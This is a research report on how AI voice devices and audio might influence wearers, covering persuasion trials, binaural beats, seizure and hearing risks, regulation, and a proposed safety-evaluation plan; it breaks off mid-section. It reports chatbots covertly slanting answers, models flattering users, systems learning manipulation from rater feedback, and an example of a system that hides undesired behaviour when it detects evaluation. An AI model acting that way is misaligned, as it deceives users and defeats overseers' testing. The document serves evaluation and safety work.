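People might become attached to an AI device's human-sounding voice more readily than to text. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and also varied the topics of conversation. According to the revised version of October 2025, neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

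If the three modes had equal numbers, each had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations with 80% power. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect of voice over four weeks. It does not rule out a small effect, or one that takes longer to develop.

Tone can have a much larger effect on a single decision. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, gave synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin an authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant tone. The authoritative tone raised the rate at which people chose a targeted false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, the rate for a targeted product rose from 2.9% to 61.7%. Listeners often failed to notice the manipulation, though exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance.

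Those are very large effects for a change of tone, and they come from only 36 participants. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of tone outside the laboratory. People who don't know the answer to a question and have never used the product on offer have little besides the voice to go on. Tone probably matters much less when the listener already has an opinion.

Friendliness is not a reliable way to persuade people. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), warmth alone or personal context alone made an assistant less persuasive than a plain one. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain assistant.

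Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side or the other, or had no instruction to take a side. Opinions shifted in favour of feminism even when the model had no such instruction. The model flattered or accommodated people in almost every conversation. This affected how they experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. A spoken assistant can evidently change opinions without being instructed to, and flattery may improve the company's ratings more than it increases the assistant's influence.

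### Persuasion by conversation

Larger studies of persuasion have mostly used text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. AI moved agreement by about 13 points relative to a chat on a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, moved it by about 8. In a separate test, AI raised people's donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

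The AI's lead came from writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive, and participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

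Speech would also slow an AI down. At a typical 150 words a minute, a 294-word turn takes about two minutes to say, and few people would sit through that every time. An AI that talked for half of a 14-minute conversation could say about 1,050 words. In the typed conversations, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words and the slowed one about 350. If spoken words persuade as well as written ones, a talking device's persuasiveness would fall between theirs and match or exceed a coached debater's. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, which they list as a question for future research.

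When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. It also found that a conversation persuaded 41 to 52% more than a single AI-written message. For one-way audio, J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes a field experiment, published in 2012, in which automated phone calls changed neither turnout nor vote choice.

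*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that how far a combination moved people's opinions did not predict how far it moved their behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to act.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation that the researchers had set up. A company that wanted to steer its users quietly would have to wait for a suitable moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works. They built a chatbot that offered both voice and text, and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three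 groups for another eight weeks.

For one group, whenever the subject fitted the conversation, the chatbot argued in passing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. In the earlier four weeks, the researchers had also run an intermediate test, paying people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly favoured it or gave a balanced view.

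| What the chatbot did | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Argued in passing about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Gave slanted answers on social media, a topic users had agreed to discuss | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

Eight weeks of covert argument changed the share of people who would support a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 21 points reflect people changing sides, so they are not comparable with the 13 points on Hackenburg and colleagues' agreement scale.

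Covert persuasion failed partly because many users never encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in that group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Among users who received the argument because of the group they were in, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One possible reason is that the chatbot typically spent only 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An effect of 1 percentage point, if real, would still change the minds of 100,000 people in a user base of ten million.

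The social media test is the closest to what an AI device could do every day. When a user asks about a topic, the device has an opening to give a slanted answer, which can shift opinion without looking like an argument. An assistant that listens all day would find more openings than a chatbot that waits for typed questions. In the basic-income experiment, however, the third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

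A company could also train a system on the results of its conversations, much as it could with music. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with how much they persuaded people could help to train a more persuasive AI. The maker of a popular assistant could collect similar labels whenever a user bought something after a conversation.

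Persuasion by conversation is not an effect of audio, since the words would also work on a screen, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants typed. These studies are therefore not good evidence for the power of sound, let alone for entrainment. They still matter for the wearer's safety, because the same earbuds deliver the music, the tone of voice and the words, and one system could tune all three towards the same outcome.

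The distinction does matter for catching manipulation. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where outside auditors can find it. A transcript would reveal a slanted answer about basic income, but not an authoritative tone or background music.

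## Products in use, surveys of listeners and reported harms

About one in twenty respondents to a large international drug survey had used binaural beats to alter their state of mind. Case reports show that sound can, very rarely, trigger a seizure. Neither the survey nor the case reports can show how often audio causes headaches, poor sleep or low mood, and most researchers who test sound do not ask about side effects systematically. The danger of loud sound to hearing, however, is understood well enough for health authorities to set a weekly exposure limit.

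### Who listens, and why

Barratt, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Who uses digital drugs?*, analysed 30,896 responses from 22 countries to the Global Drug Survey 2021, an anonymous online questionnaire. "Digital drugs" are audio tracks that supposedly change the listener's state of mind. About 1,640 respondents (5.3%) said they had used binaural beats to experience altered states. They tended to be younger than the rest and were more likely to have recently taken cannabis, psychedelics or novel drugs. After adjusting for other factors, men were less likely than others to use the beats.

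Listeners could give more than one reason.

| Reason for listening | Share of listeners |
|---|---|
| To relax or fall asleep | 72.2% |
| To connect with themselves | 53.1% |
| To change their mood | 34.7% |
| To connect with something bigger than themselves | 22.5% |
| To get an effect similar to that of other drugs | 11.7% |

Only about 190 people, or 0.6% of everyone surveyed, were looking for a drug-like effect, so the name "digital drug" fits few of these people. That motive was about twice as common among listeners who used classic psychedelics (16.5%) as among those who did not (7.9%).

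Use varied widely by country. *Audio files are being used as digital drugs*, published by the lead researcher's university, RMIT, gives 16% for the United States, 14% for Mexico, 11.5% for Brazil and 7% for Australia. Barratt says the audio is not necessarily a gateway to drugs, since most listeners already used them. This argument is reasonable, but a single survey cannot show which habit came first.

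The survey's main weakness is its sample. *Non‐Prescribed Gabapentinoid Use*, a paper on prescription drugs that uses the same survey, explains that the organisers recruited people through the media, social media and organisations that try to reduce the harm from drugs, so the survey was more likely to reach people with a history of drug use. The survey also ran from December 2020 to March 2021, when the pandemic kept many people at home.

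With so many responses, chance would move the 5.3% by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but a large sample does not correct for bias in how respondents were recruited. In an invented example, 60% of respondents had recently used an illegal drug, against 15% of the general population, and 7% of drug users and 2.75% of other people listened to beats. The survey would then find 5.3%, while the true rate in the population would be 3.4%. The survey could also underestimate use, because someone who plays a "focus" track at work might not think of it as seeking an altered state and would answer no.

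The survey is good evidence that the practice exists in many countries and that most listeners want rest rather than a high. It does not reliably show how common the practice is, and its researchers set out to describe use, not harm.

### What sellers claim and what they cite

Anyone with simple sound software can make a binaural beat and post it online without evidence of its effects. Klichowski and colleagues, whose home experiment found that beats worsened reasoning, describe huge numbers of recordings on one video site with labels such as "genius brain frequency". These tracks last from several dozen minutes to a dozen hours, whereas people in laboratory studies usually hear beats for a few minutes on one visit. Even a well-designed five-minute study would provide little evidence about the effects of playing a beat all night.

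Some listeners don't hear the product described on the label. Barratt and colleagues found that people mostly reached the audio through video sites on their phones, and a binaural beat played through a phone's speaker is no longer binaural. Venkatesan and colleagues tested whether 450 people recruited online were wearing working headphones, and 135 failed. About one in five people who do wear headphones also fail this test, so the result suggests that roughly one in eight did not have a working pair on. These people had signed up for a paid listening study, and casual listeners are probably less careful.

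Sellers differ in how well their evidence fits the product. Brain.fm supports its claims about entrainment with studies of the auditory steady-state response, but its own attention experiments, though weak, are more relevant to what buyers want. NextSense sells earbuds, while the published trials of timed sound used laboratory equipment or headbands. Elemind tested its own headband on poor sleepers, which is the right kind of evidence, although the trial had weaknesses.

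Industry research can also misreport survey figures. Venkatesan and colleagues, some of whom work for Universal Music Group, cite the drug survey as showing that 5.3% of respondents used binaural beats "for stress relief", and present this as support for growing use. The 5.3% includes everyone who used the beats to seek an altered state for any reason. About 3.8% of the sample used them to relax or fall asleep, and a single survey cannot show growth.

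### Seizures set off by sound

In a small number of people with epilepsy, a specific trigger consistently brings on a seizure. Hanif and Musick (2021), in *Reflex Epilepsy*, put the prevalence of music-triggered epilepsy at about 1 in 10 million people. Light is a much more common trigger. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram* cites an estimate of 1 in 10,000 people, rising to 1 in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24.

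The figure for music is probably too low, because a seizure can start several minutes into a piece and the patient may not connect it to the music. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, light would still trigger seizures in 100 times as many people as music.

The harm from flashing light depends on its rate, brightness and contrast. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* reports that most photosensitive patients react to 10 to 30 flashes a second, and some to rates anywhere from 2 to 60. The wider range includes the 40 Hz used in the Alzheimer's headsets.

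Seizures triggered by music often depend on what the music means to the listener. According to *Musicogenic seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy*, music was the only trigger in 78% of patients in one review, and other sounds were the only trigger in 4%. The triggering music differs from patient to patient and often has emotional significance. Hanif and Musick describe a brain-scanning study in which emotionally charged music provoked a seizure, while neutral music activated only the right auditory cortex.

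For these patients, a favourite song is probably a bigger risk than a steady beat. A system that chose music by how strongly the listener responded would be more likely than a random playlist to play the trigger. Testing the device on other people would not reveal the problem, because most people have no trigger and the rest have different ones.

Speech can also trigger seizures. *Podcast‐induced reflex seizures* (Cao, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 56-year-old woman with long-standing epilepsy who noticed that listening to male narrators, especially in podcasts of Christian sermons, brought on her seizures. She also had attacks that resembled seizures but were not epileptic, so her own account could not show which kind the podcasts caused. Doctors admitted her to hospital and recorded four epileptic seizures while she listened, all starting in the right temporal lobe, and one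 spread into a convulsion. Cao and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged speech can trigger a seizure without music. An AI voice could presumably do this too, though only in someone with the same rare susceptibility.

A case like this proves that something can happen, but not how often. Doctors write up surprising cases, and nobody counts the listeners who had no trouble. Many seizures also go unpublished. The paper on the flicker electroretinogram, an eye test that uses 30 flashes a second, describes a seizure in a patient with no history of epilepsy. A search of the medical literature found only one earlier case. The test is routine, so the risk must be low, but there could easily have been many more seizures than the two published.

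When a Pokémon cartoon with flashing images sent hundreds of Japanese viewers to hospital on a single evening in 1997, the cause was soon obvious because so many people were affected at once. Seizures caused by sound from earbuds would be harder to trace. They would happen one at a time, mostly to people who already had epilepsy, and a doctor might never ask what the patient had been listening to.

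### Headaches, tinnitus and low mood

Complaints less serious than a seizure are harder to count because few researchers ask about them. Yang and colleagues' review lists eight human studies of rhythmic sound or music. In six, the researchers did not assess or report adverse events systematically. The other two combined sound with flashing light, so these studies provide no systematic safety data on sound alone.

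One of those two studies gave ten people with very early Alzheimer's an hour of 40 Hz light and sound a day. Possible side effects included dizziness, headache, worsened hearing and tinnitus (a ringing or buzzing with no outside source). All were mild, but without a sham group it is unclear whether the device caused them. The other study, an early analysis of Cognito's dementia trial, included a sham group. Possible side effects occurred in 8 of 19 patients with the real device and 4 of 12 with the sham.

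*Combined aromatherapy and music or sound for emotional distress*, a review of trials with shorter sessions published between 2019 and 2026, found no report of a serious adverse event caused by treatment. But most of those trials had no system for recording headache, nausea, discomfort from the sound or reasons for dropping out.

Listeners often report harms when researchers ask about them. In *Clinical trial on tonal tinnitus with tailor-made notched music training*, patients with tinnitus listened either to music from which the researchers had removed the frequencies around the patient's own tinnitus tone or to a placebo version. Of the 92 who filled in a questionnaire about harms, 27 (29%) reported at least one. The most common was louder tinnitus, in ten people. Of the 27, 12 were in the treatment group and 15 in the placebo group, so removing the frequencies probably did not cause the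 harms. Because both groups listened to music, the trial cannot show whether listening made some people's tinnitus worse or whether it would have fluctuated anyway.

Evidence on mood has the same weakness when there is no comparison. In *Brain Responses to a 6-Hz Binaural Beat*, listeners filled in a mood questionnaire before and after half an hour of the beat. Afterwards they scored higher on anger, depression, fatigue and confusion, and lower on tension and vigour. By far the largest change was in sleepiness, which rose from 1.3 to 3.2, whereas the rating for "depressed" rose only from 0.24 to 0.41. Sitting still for half an hour with a monotonous sound could account for all these changes, so they are weak evidence that the beat reduces tension or increases depression. Venkatesan and colleagues found that people grew sleepier during 30 minutes of listening whether they heard music with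 beats, beats alone or a steady tone.

Some harms never lead to a complaint because the listener cannot feel them. Few people would notice slightly worse reasoning while listening to a beat, or shallower sleep after badly timed sounds, without a test score or a sleep recording.

Common complaints are just as hard to trace from user reports. Roughly one person in six has a headache on any given day, so a million users of a device would have about 160,000 headaches a day unrelated to it. If the sound gave one user in a hundred a headache, the total would rise by 10,000, and no user could tell whether the sound had caused theirs. A company that only waited for complaints would probably miss the increase, but one that asked 40,000 users of each of two versions of the sound about headaches would see the difference clearly, at nearly four standard errors.

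Audio can also do harm by taking the place of treatment. The Conversation's *What are binaural beats and do they affect our brain*, written by members of the survey team, mentions people who used the beats for pain relief. According to RMIT, many listeners saw them as a source of help, including for sleep. Using audio alongside a painkiller or insomnia therapy is harmless enough, but using it for a year instead of seeing a doctor may not be. Neither account mentions whether anyone did this. Someone who did would have an untreated illness but no side effect to report.

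### Hearing damage

Loud sound destroys sensory cells in the inner ear, and in humans these cells do not grow back. The loss is usually gradual, often begins with high-pitched sounds and can bring permanent tinnitus. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that more than a billion young people are at risk from loud music at venues and through earphones. Klichowski and colleagues mention a suggestion that frequent, prolonged and loud use of binaural beats could harm hearing, but the same is true of any sound, with or without a beat.

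The damage depends on the total sound energy that reaches the ear, which combines loudness and time. In 2018 the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, set out a standard for personal audio devices. It allows adults an average of 80 decibels for 40 hours a week. The decibel scale is logarithmic, and each extra 3 decibels roughly doubles the energy, so the safe time halves. For an average level of L decibels, weighted to match the ear's sensitivity, the weekly limit is

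hours per week = 40 × 10^((80 − L)/10).

| Average level | Weekly limit for adults |
|---|---|
| 75 decibels | about 126 hours |
| 80 decibels | 40 hours |
| 85 decibels | about 12.5 hours |
| 90 decibels | 4 hours |
| 95 decibels | about 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 100 decibels | about 24 minutes |

The standard starts from 75 decibels for children instead of 80, which cuts every listening time in the table to about a third. Exposures add up over the week, and one hour at 95 decibels uses nearly 80% of an adult's weekly allowance. People differ in how easily loud sound damages their hearing, so the limit doesn't sharply separate safe from unsafe exposure.

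A quiet beat poses almost no danger by this measure. Listeners in a pretest by Venkatesan and colleagues preferred the beat alone at about 55 decibels, and playing it at that level day and night would use about 1% of the weekly allowance. The risk comes from louder music played with the beat, turning up the volume on a noisy train, and long hours of listening.

Listening time matters most for a device that people rarely take off. Someone who plays sound for 16 hours every day would need to keep the average below about 75.5 decibels to stay within the weekly limit. Someone who plays a 12-hour track every day could average about 77. Many people listen at these levels or above without finding them loud. Makers also have a reason to monitor what their software learns. If a system found that people rated music as more energising when it played 5 decibels louder, and raised the level from 80 to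 85 decibels, the wearer would reach the weekly limit in 12.5 hours instead of 40.

The limit on sound exposure to protect hearing has the strongest safety evidence in this field because that evidence does not depend on anyone reporting harm. Researchers have measured the hearing of workers exposed to known noise levels for years, and a phone or earbud can estimate the listener's sound dose during playback.

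### AI devices on sale or announced

Technology companies released or announced a series of AI gadgets in the second half of 2026. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* (2026) lists bag charms, smart speakers and digital work badges among them. The table includes one speaker and devices that people wear or carry.

| Device | Status in early December 2026 | Known features |
|---|---|---|
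| Meta Muse Charm | Launched at $299 | Two cameras, a small screen and its own 5G connection |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses | Listed on Meta's website | Sound and a voice assistant, no camera, 12-hour battery |
| Nothing Ear (note) | Announced, with details due on 8 December | Earbuds with AI note-taking |
| Samsung AI glasses | Expected in mid-December | First sales in the United States and South Korea |
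| OpenAI's first device | Reported, not released | A screen-free speaker with a camera and moving parts |

The details of the Charm come from GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026), and those of the audio glasses from The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), *Nothing’s Ear (note) is a pair of earbuds with built-in AI notetaking*, describes the earbuds. Mangalam (2026), *Samsung’s first AI glasses could arrive in December*, repeats a South Korean report about Samsung's glasses, and Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relies on Bloomberg for its account of OpenAI's speaker.

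Companies sell these devices to take notes and run errands, not to change the wearer's mood. Meta advertises the Charm for capturing notes, setting reminders and getting tasks done. Meta's assistant, Muse, also works through the company's glasses, which let wearers shop and make appointments by voice. The evidence on persuasion is therefore more relevant to these products than the evidence on beats.

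Sensors that read the body are more common in ordinary earbuds and watches. Apple's AirPods Pro 3, on sale since September 2025, measure heart rate with a light sensor in the ear, and a few specialised products record brain waves. Earbuds that adapt their sound mostly respond to the surroundings, for instance by lowering the volume when the wearer starts to speak. Some apps also adapt to the listener, such as Endel, which generates background sound that changes with the time of day and the listener's heart rate. Many people therefore already have the hardware for AI-optimised audio, and a company could add the learning system through a software update. Hall (2026) reports in *Nothing's first AI product isn't an app but it relies on one* that Nothing's earbuds will depend on an app, so their behaviour could change after purchase without new hardware.

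The privacy risk depends as much on the data a company keeps as on the data its device collects. In April 2025 Meta told owners of its Ray-Ban glasses that it would store their voice recordings by default, for up to a year, to improve its products. Owners could delete recordings but could no longer opt out of storage. That December the company began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Leaving the camera out of the audio glasses removes one privacy concern, but the microphone still collects most of the information that would be useful to a persuasive system.

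Announcements and privacy policies are weak evidence about a device's influence on its wearers, because companies choose which functions to disclose in them. A company might not mention in either that its device chooses a warmer voice because it keeps people talking. User reviews would not reveal this either, since people who heard the warmer voice would have nothing to compare it with.

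## What a safety evaluation of a wearable AI device should test

A company's announcements and its customers' reviews reveal little about how a device influences the people who wear it, so somebody has to test for that influence. Existing rules give makers reasons to run tests but few instructions. The European Union forbids some kinds of influence without prescribing how to look for them, and American regulators leave most relaxation and focus products alone.

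### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that manipulate people harmfully since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions. A system breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

1. A company puts the system on the market, or someone puts it into service or uses it.
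2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include words or sounds that are too quiet to notice or are masked by other audio. It also counts background audio that makes users anxious as manipulative if it influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

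A hidden 10 Hz pulse in a music app would probably meet the second condition and fail the third, because no trial has shown that such a pulse reliably changes anyone's decisions. A talking device that makes people dependent on it is more likely to meet all four. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses human-like speech and emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour.

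The maker doesn't have to intend the harm. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, for instance when manipulation gets it better feedback from human raters. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, also expressly includes harms that accumulate over time. Both points matter for a device that adjusts its sound every day to raise some score.

Most ordinary products fall outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a music platform that infers its users' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. A platform that dropped this precaution because sad songs kept people listening would be harder to defend. A language course that uses subliminal techniques does not count as manipulative if it does so openly and learners have freely agreed to them.

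### Devices that read emotions

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Commission counts voice, heartbeat and EEG as biometric data, but not the content of a written text. The rules might therefore not apply to a device that inferred its wearer's mood from a transcript, though they would if it used tone of voice.

Under the EU AI Act, fatigue and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so headphones that only detected fatigue would not be emotion recognition systems. A "focus" score is less clear, because the European Commission treats measuring employees' boredom, or students' interest and attention, as emotion recognition. Employers and schools may not use emotion recognition systems except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere the systems are legal but "high-risk", so their makers must assess and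 manage the risks. Someone who uses one privately has no duties under the Act, but the maker still does.

The dates changed in July 2026, when a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force. The table combines Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

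| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation, and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties, including those for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

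According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the duty to inform people falls on organisations that use these systems. This duty fits a call centre that analyses its customers' voices better than it fits earbuds bought for private use.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes. The draft classes smartwatch AI as high-risk if it detects feelings while tracking heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. Earbuds that infer mood from heart rate would presumably fall in the same category, but not earbuds that use heart rate only to count calories.

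### Medical-device law and UNESCO

In the United States, FDA oversight depends mostly on what the seller claims. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding policy issued on 6 January, covers low-risk products marketed for relaxation, sleep or concentration without mentioning a disease. Software that plays music to "soothe and relax" is not a medical device. The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk hardware sold for general wellness is a medical device or whether it complies with device rules.

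Under the FDA's general wellness policy, earbuds that pulse sound to "improve concentration" could probably be sold in the United States without an FDA review. The policy would not cover the same earbuds if they were sold to treat an anxiety disorder. It also would not cover a device that sends electricity through the head to improve memory, because the FDA does not consider electrical stimulation low-risk. The FDA warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, so a seller who presents wellness status as approval is misleading buyers.

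EU device law covers some brain stimulators that have no medical purpose, and in December 2022 the Commission changed their risk class at the request of six member states. The legal definition, as quoted by the European Ombudsman, covers equipment that applies electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the skull, and a recital to the Commission's rules for these products repeats that limit. Sound is a pressure wave, so audio devices do not fit the definition, even if their makers advertise an effect on the brain. An audio device would still come under ordinary medical-device law if its maker claimed that it treated a disease.

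UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025, also covers data such as heart-rate variability and skin conductance, which can reveal mental states without a brain sensor. According to the summary by UNESCO's British, Canadian and German national commissions, smart earbuds with neural sensors should have a simple way to opt out. Governments should also address nudging, marketing during sleep and closed-loop systems. The Recommendation is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* and UN News (2025).

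### What developers already test

Developers of voice models publish some safety tests, mostly of what the model says and whose voice it uses. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, describes tests of whether the model would imitate a real person's voice without permission, identify people from their voices, guess sensitive traits from how someone sounded, understand different accents equally well, and refuse harmful requests in speech as reliably as in text.

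OpenAI also tested persuasion by voice on more than 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips by humans, and AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with humans. A week later the effects had almost vanished. This is useful evidence about a single attempt to persuade strangers on politics, but a wearer may talk to the same voice every day and come to trust it.

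In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk that its Preparedness Framework tracks. That October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Its four-week trial of voice and text with MIT is closer still to the kind of evaluation a wearable needs. None of these evaluations covered background music, hidden pulses or sound that adapts to the wearer's body. Those omissions are understandable for a chatbot, but an evaluation of earbuds should include them.

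### A plan in order of likely harm

The plan starts with the routes that have the best evidence of an effect. The table separates existing requirements, proposals by UNESCO or the WHO, and points that are only inferred from the evidence.

| Item | Existing requirement | Published proposal | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Optimised outcome and body signals | EU disclosure and risk-management duties for emotion recognition | UNESCO: opt-outs, limits on closed-loop systems | Name the outcome; check which signals change the sound |
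| 2. Voice and content | EU ban on harmful manipulation, with no set test | – | Compare with a neutral version for weeks |
| 3. Sound level and duration | European standards for music players | WHO–ITU weekly limit | Check whether the system learns to play louder |
| 4. Output audit | EU ban on harmful subliminal techniques, with no set test | – | The whole audit |
| 5. EEG | – | – | The whole test |
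| 6. Mood and attention trial | – | – | The whole trial |
| People at higher risk | EU ban on exploiting age, disability or poverty | UNESCO: protections for children | Separate tests for each group |
| Monitoring and retesting | EU duty to stay compliant after release | – | A permanent comparison group |

### 1. What the system optimises, and which signals it uses

An evaluator should first ask the maker which outcome the system is optimized to increase, because many of the possible harms depend on it. A system rewarded for listening time may learn to sustain a low mood, one rewarded for a larger EEG peak may learn to play louder, and one rewarded for purchases may learn which tone of voice leads users to buy. The maker should also list every signal the system uses, including voice, movement, heart rate, location and purchases, and state which of them leave the device.

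The evaluator can check part of this list without trusting the maker. Two testers with new accounts make identical requests for a week, one at rest and the other after exercise, when their pulse is fast. They then swap roles. If the music, voice or suggestions change with the pulse, the device is using it. A similar test can show whether the device uses mood. Actors can speak the same 200 sentences in a calm voice and in a distressed one, and the evaluator can compare the answers, recommended products and prices.

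Such a difference may be appropriate if the assistant speaks more gently to a distressed person, but not if it recommends more expensive products to them. The Commission regards advertising as manipulation if it secretly reads emotions and offers higher prices when people are most likely to buy. Testing pairs of sentences takes only a few days, and a regulator could do it with devices bought in a shop.

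Evaluators should buy the devices in a shop, use ordinary accounts and spread the tests over weeks, so that the tests look like normal use. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

### 2. Voice and content, compared with a neutral version

The most plausible large harms are persuasion by conversation and dependence on a voice, and a laboratory session is too short to measure either. In a better test, people use the device for at least four weeks, and the version on sale is compared with a neutral one that has the same hardware and underlying model but a plain voice and no adaptation to mood.

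Those are two changes, and an evaluator can study both at once by dividing people into four groups.

| | Adapts to the wearer | Does not adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice as sold** | Group A | Group B |
| **Neutral voice** | Group C | Group D |

Comparing groups A and B with groups C and D measures the effect of the voice, and comparing A and C with B and D measures the effect of adaptation. Everyone counts in both comparisons, so with 215 people in each group, or 860 in all, each comparison has 430 people on each side. The design is less good at detecting an interaction, such as a warm voice that causes harm only when it also adapts. Detecting an interaction of the same size as the effect of voice or adaptation alone would take about four times as many people.

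The outcomes should include loneliness, emotional dependence on the device, time spent with other people, sleep and money spent. Evaluators should also measure opinions and product choices on a few subjects where the company has something to gain. They should ask about several unrelated subjects too, so that participants cannot guess which ones matter. They should also check the device's transcripts for slanted answers.

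A final measurement two weeks after people return the device would add information that trials of apps often lack. If wearers feel worse without the device than people who had the neutral version, it may have created dependence, or they may miss a useful product, so the questionnaire should ask what they miss.

### 3. Sound level and duration

European safety standards for portable music players cap the output at 100 decibels and require a warning before the listener goes above 85. The WHO–ITU weekly limit of 80 decibels for 40 hours is a stricter guide for people who listen all day. Evaluators should measure the level inside an artificial ear, since the fit of an earbud changes how much sound reaches the eardrum. They should calculate the dose from the hours people actually wear the device.

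Listening at 85 decibels for two hours a day adds up to 14 hours a week, above the limit of about 12.5. An assistant may reach that level without any music if it raises its volume over traffic. A test in a quiet room would miss this, so the evaluator should repeat the measurement with recorded street and train noise.

A learning system also needs a check for drift, which the four-week trial can provide if the devices record their own sound level. If the average level rises by 3 decibels between the first and last weeks with the adapting version but stays flat with the other, the system has halved its wearers' safe listening time, even though no single session was dangerous.

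### 4. An audit of the output

The next test looks for anything rhythmic in the sound that the maker has not disclosed. It requires only a recording and some standard software, because any pulse the sound carries is also in the recording. An evaluator can find it in five steps:

1. Record both channels, once from the digital signal and once from an artificial ear. The earbuds may add processing of their own.
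2. Split each channel into frequency bands, roughly as the ear does. A pulse confined to one band could disappear in the total.
3. Measure the loudness in each band every 5 milliseconds. The result is a loudness curve.
4. Calculate the spectrum of that curve, which shows how much of the variation in loudness occurs at each rate.
5. Add the left and right channels together and repeat steps 2 to 4.

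A steady pulse makes the loudness curve follow

loudness(t) = average × [1 + m · cos(2πft)]

where f is the pulse rate and m is its depth, from 0 (no pulse) to 1 (loudness falls to zero in each cycle). In the spectrum of the curve, the pulse appears as a narrow peak of height m at the rate f. The ordinary spectrum of the sound would not show this so clearly, because a 10 Hz pulse in a 400 Hz tone appears there as faint extra tones at 390 and 410 Hz.

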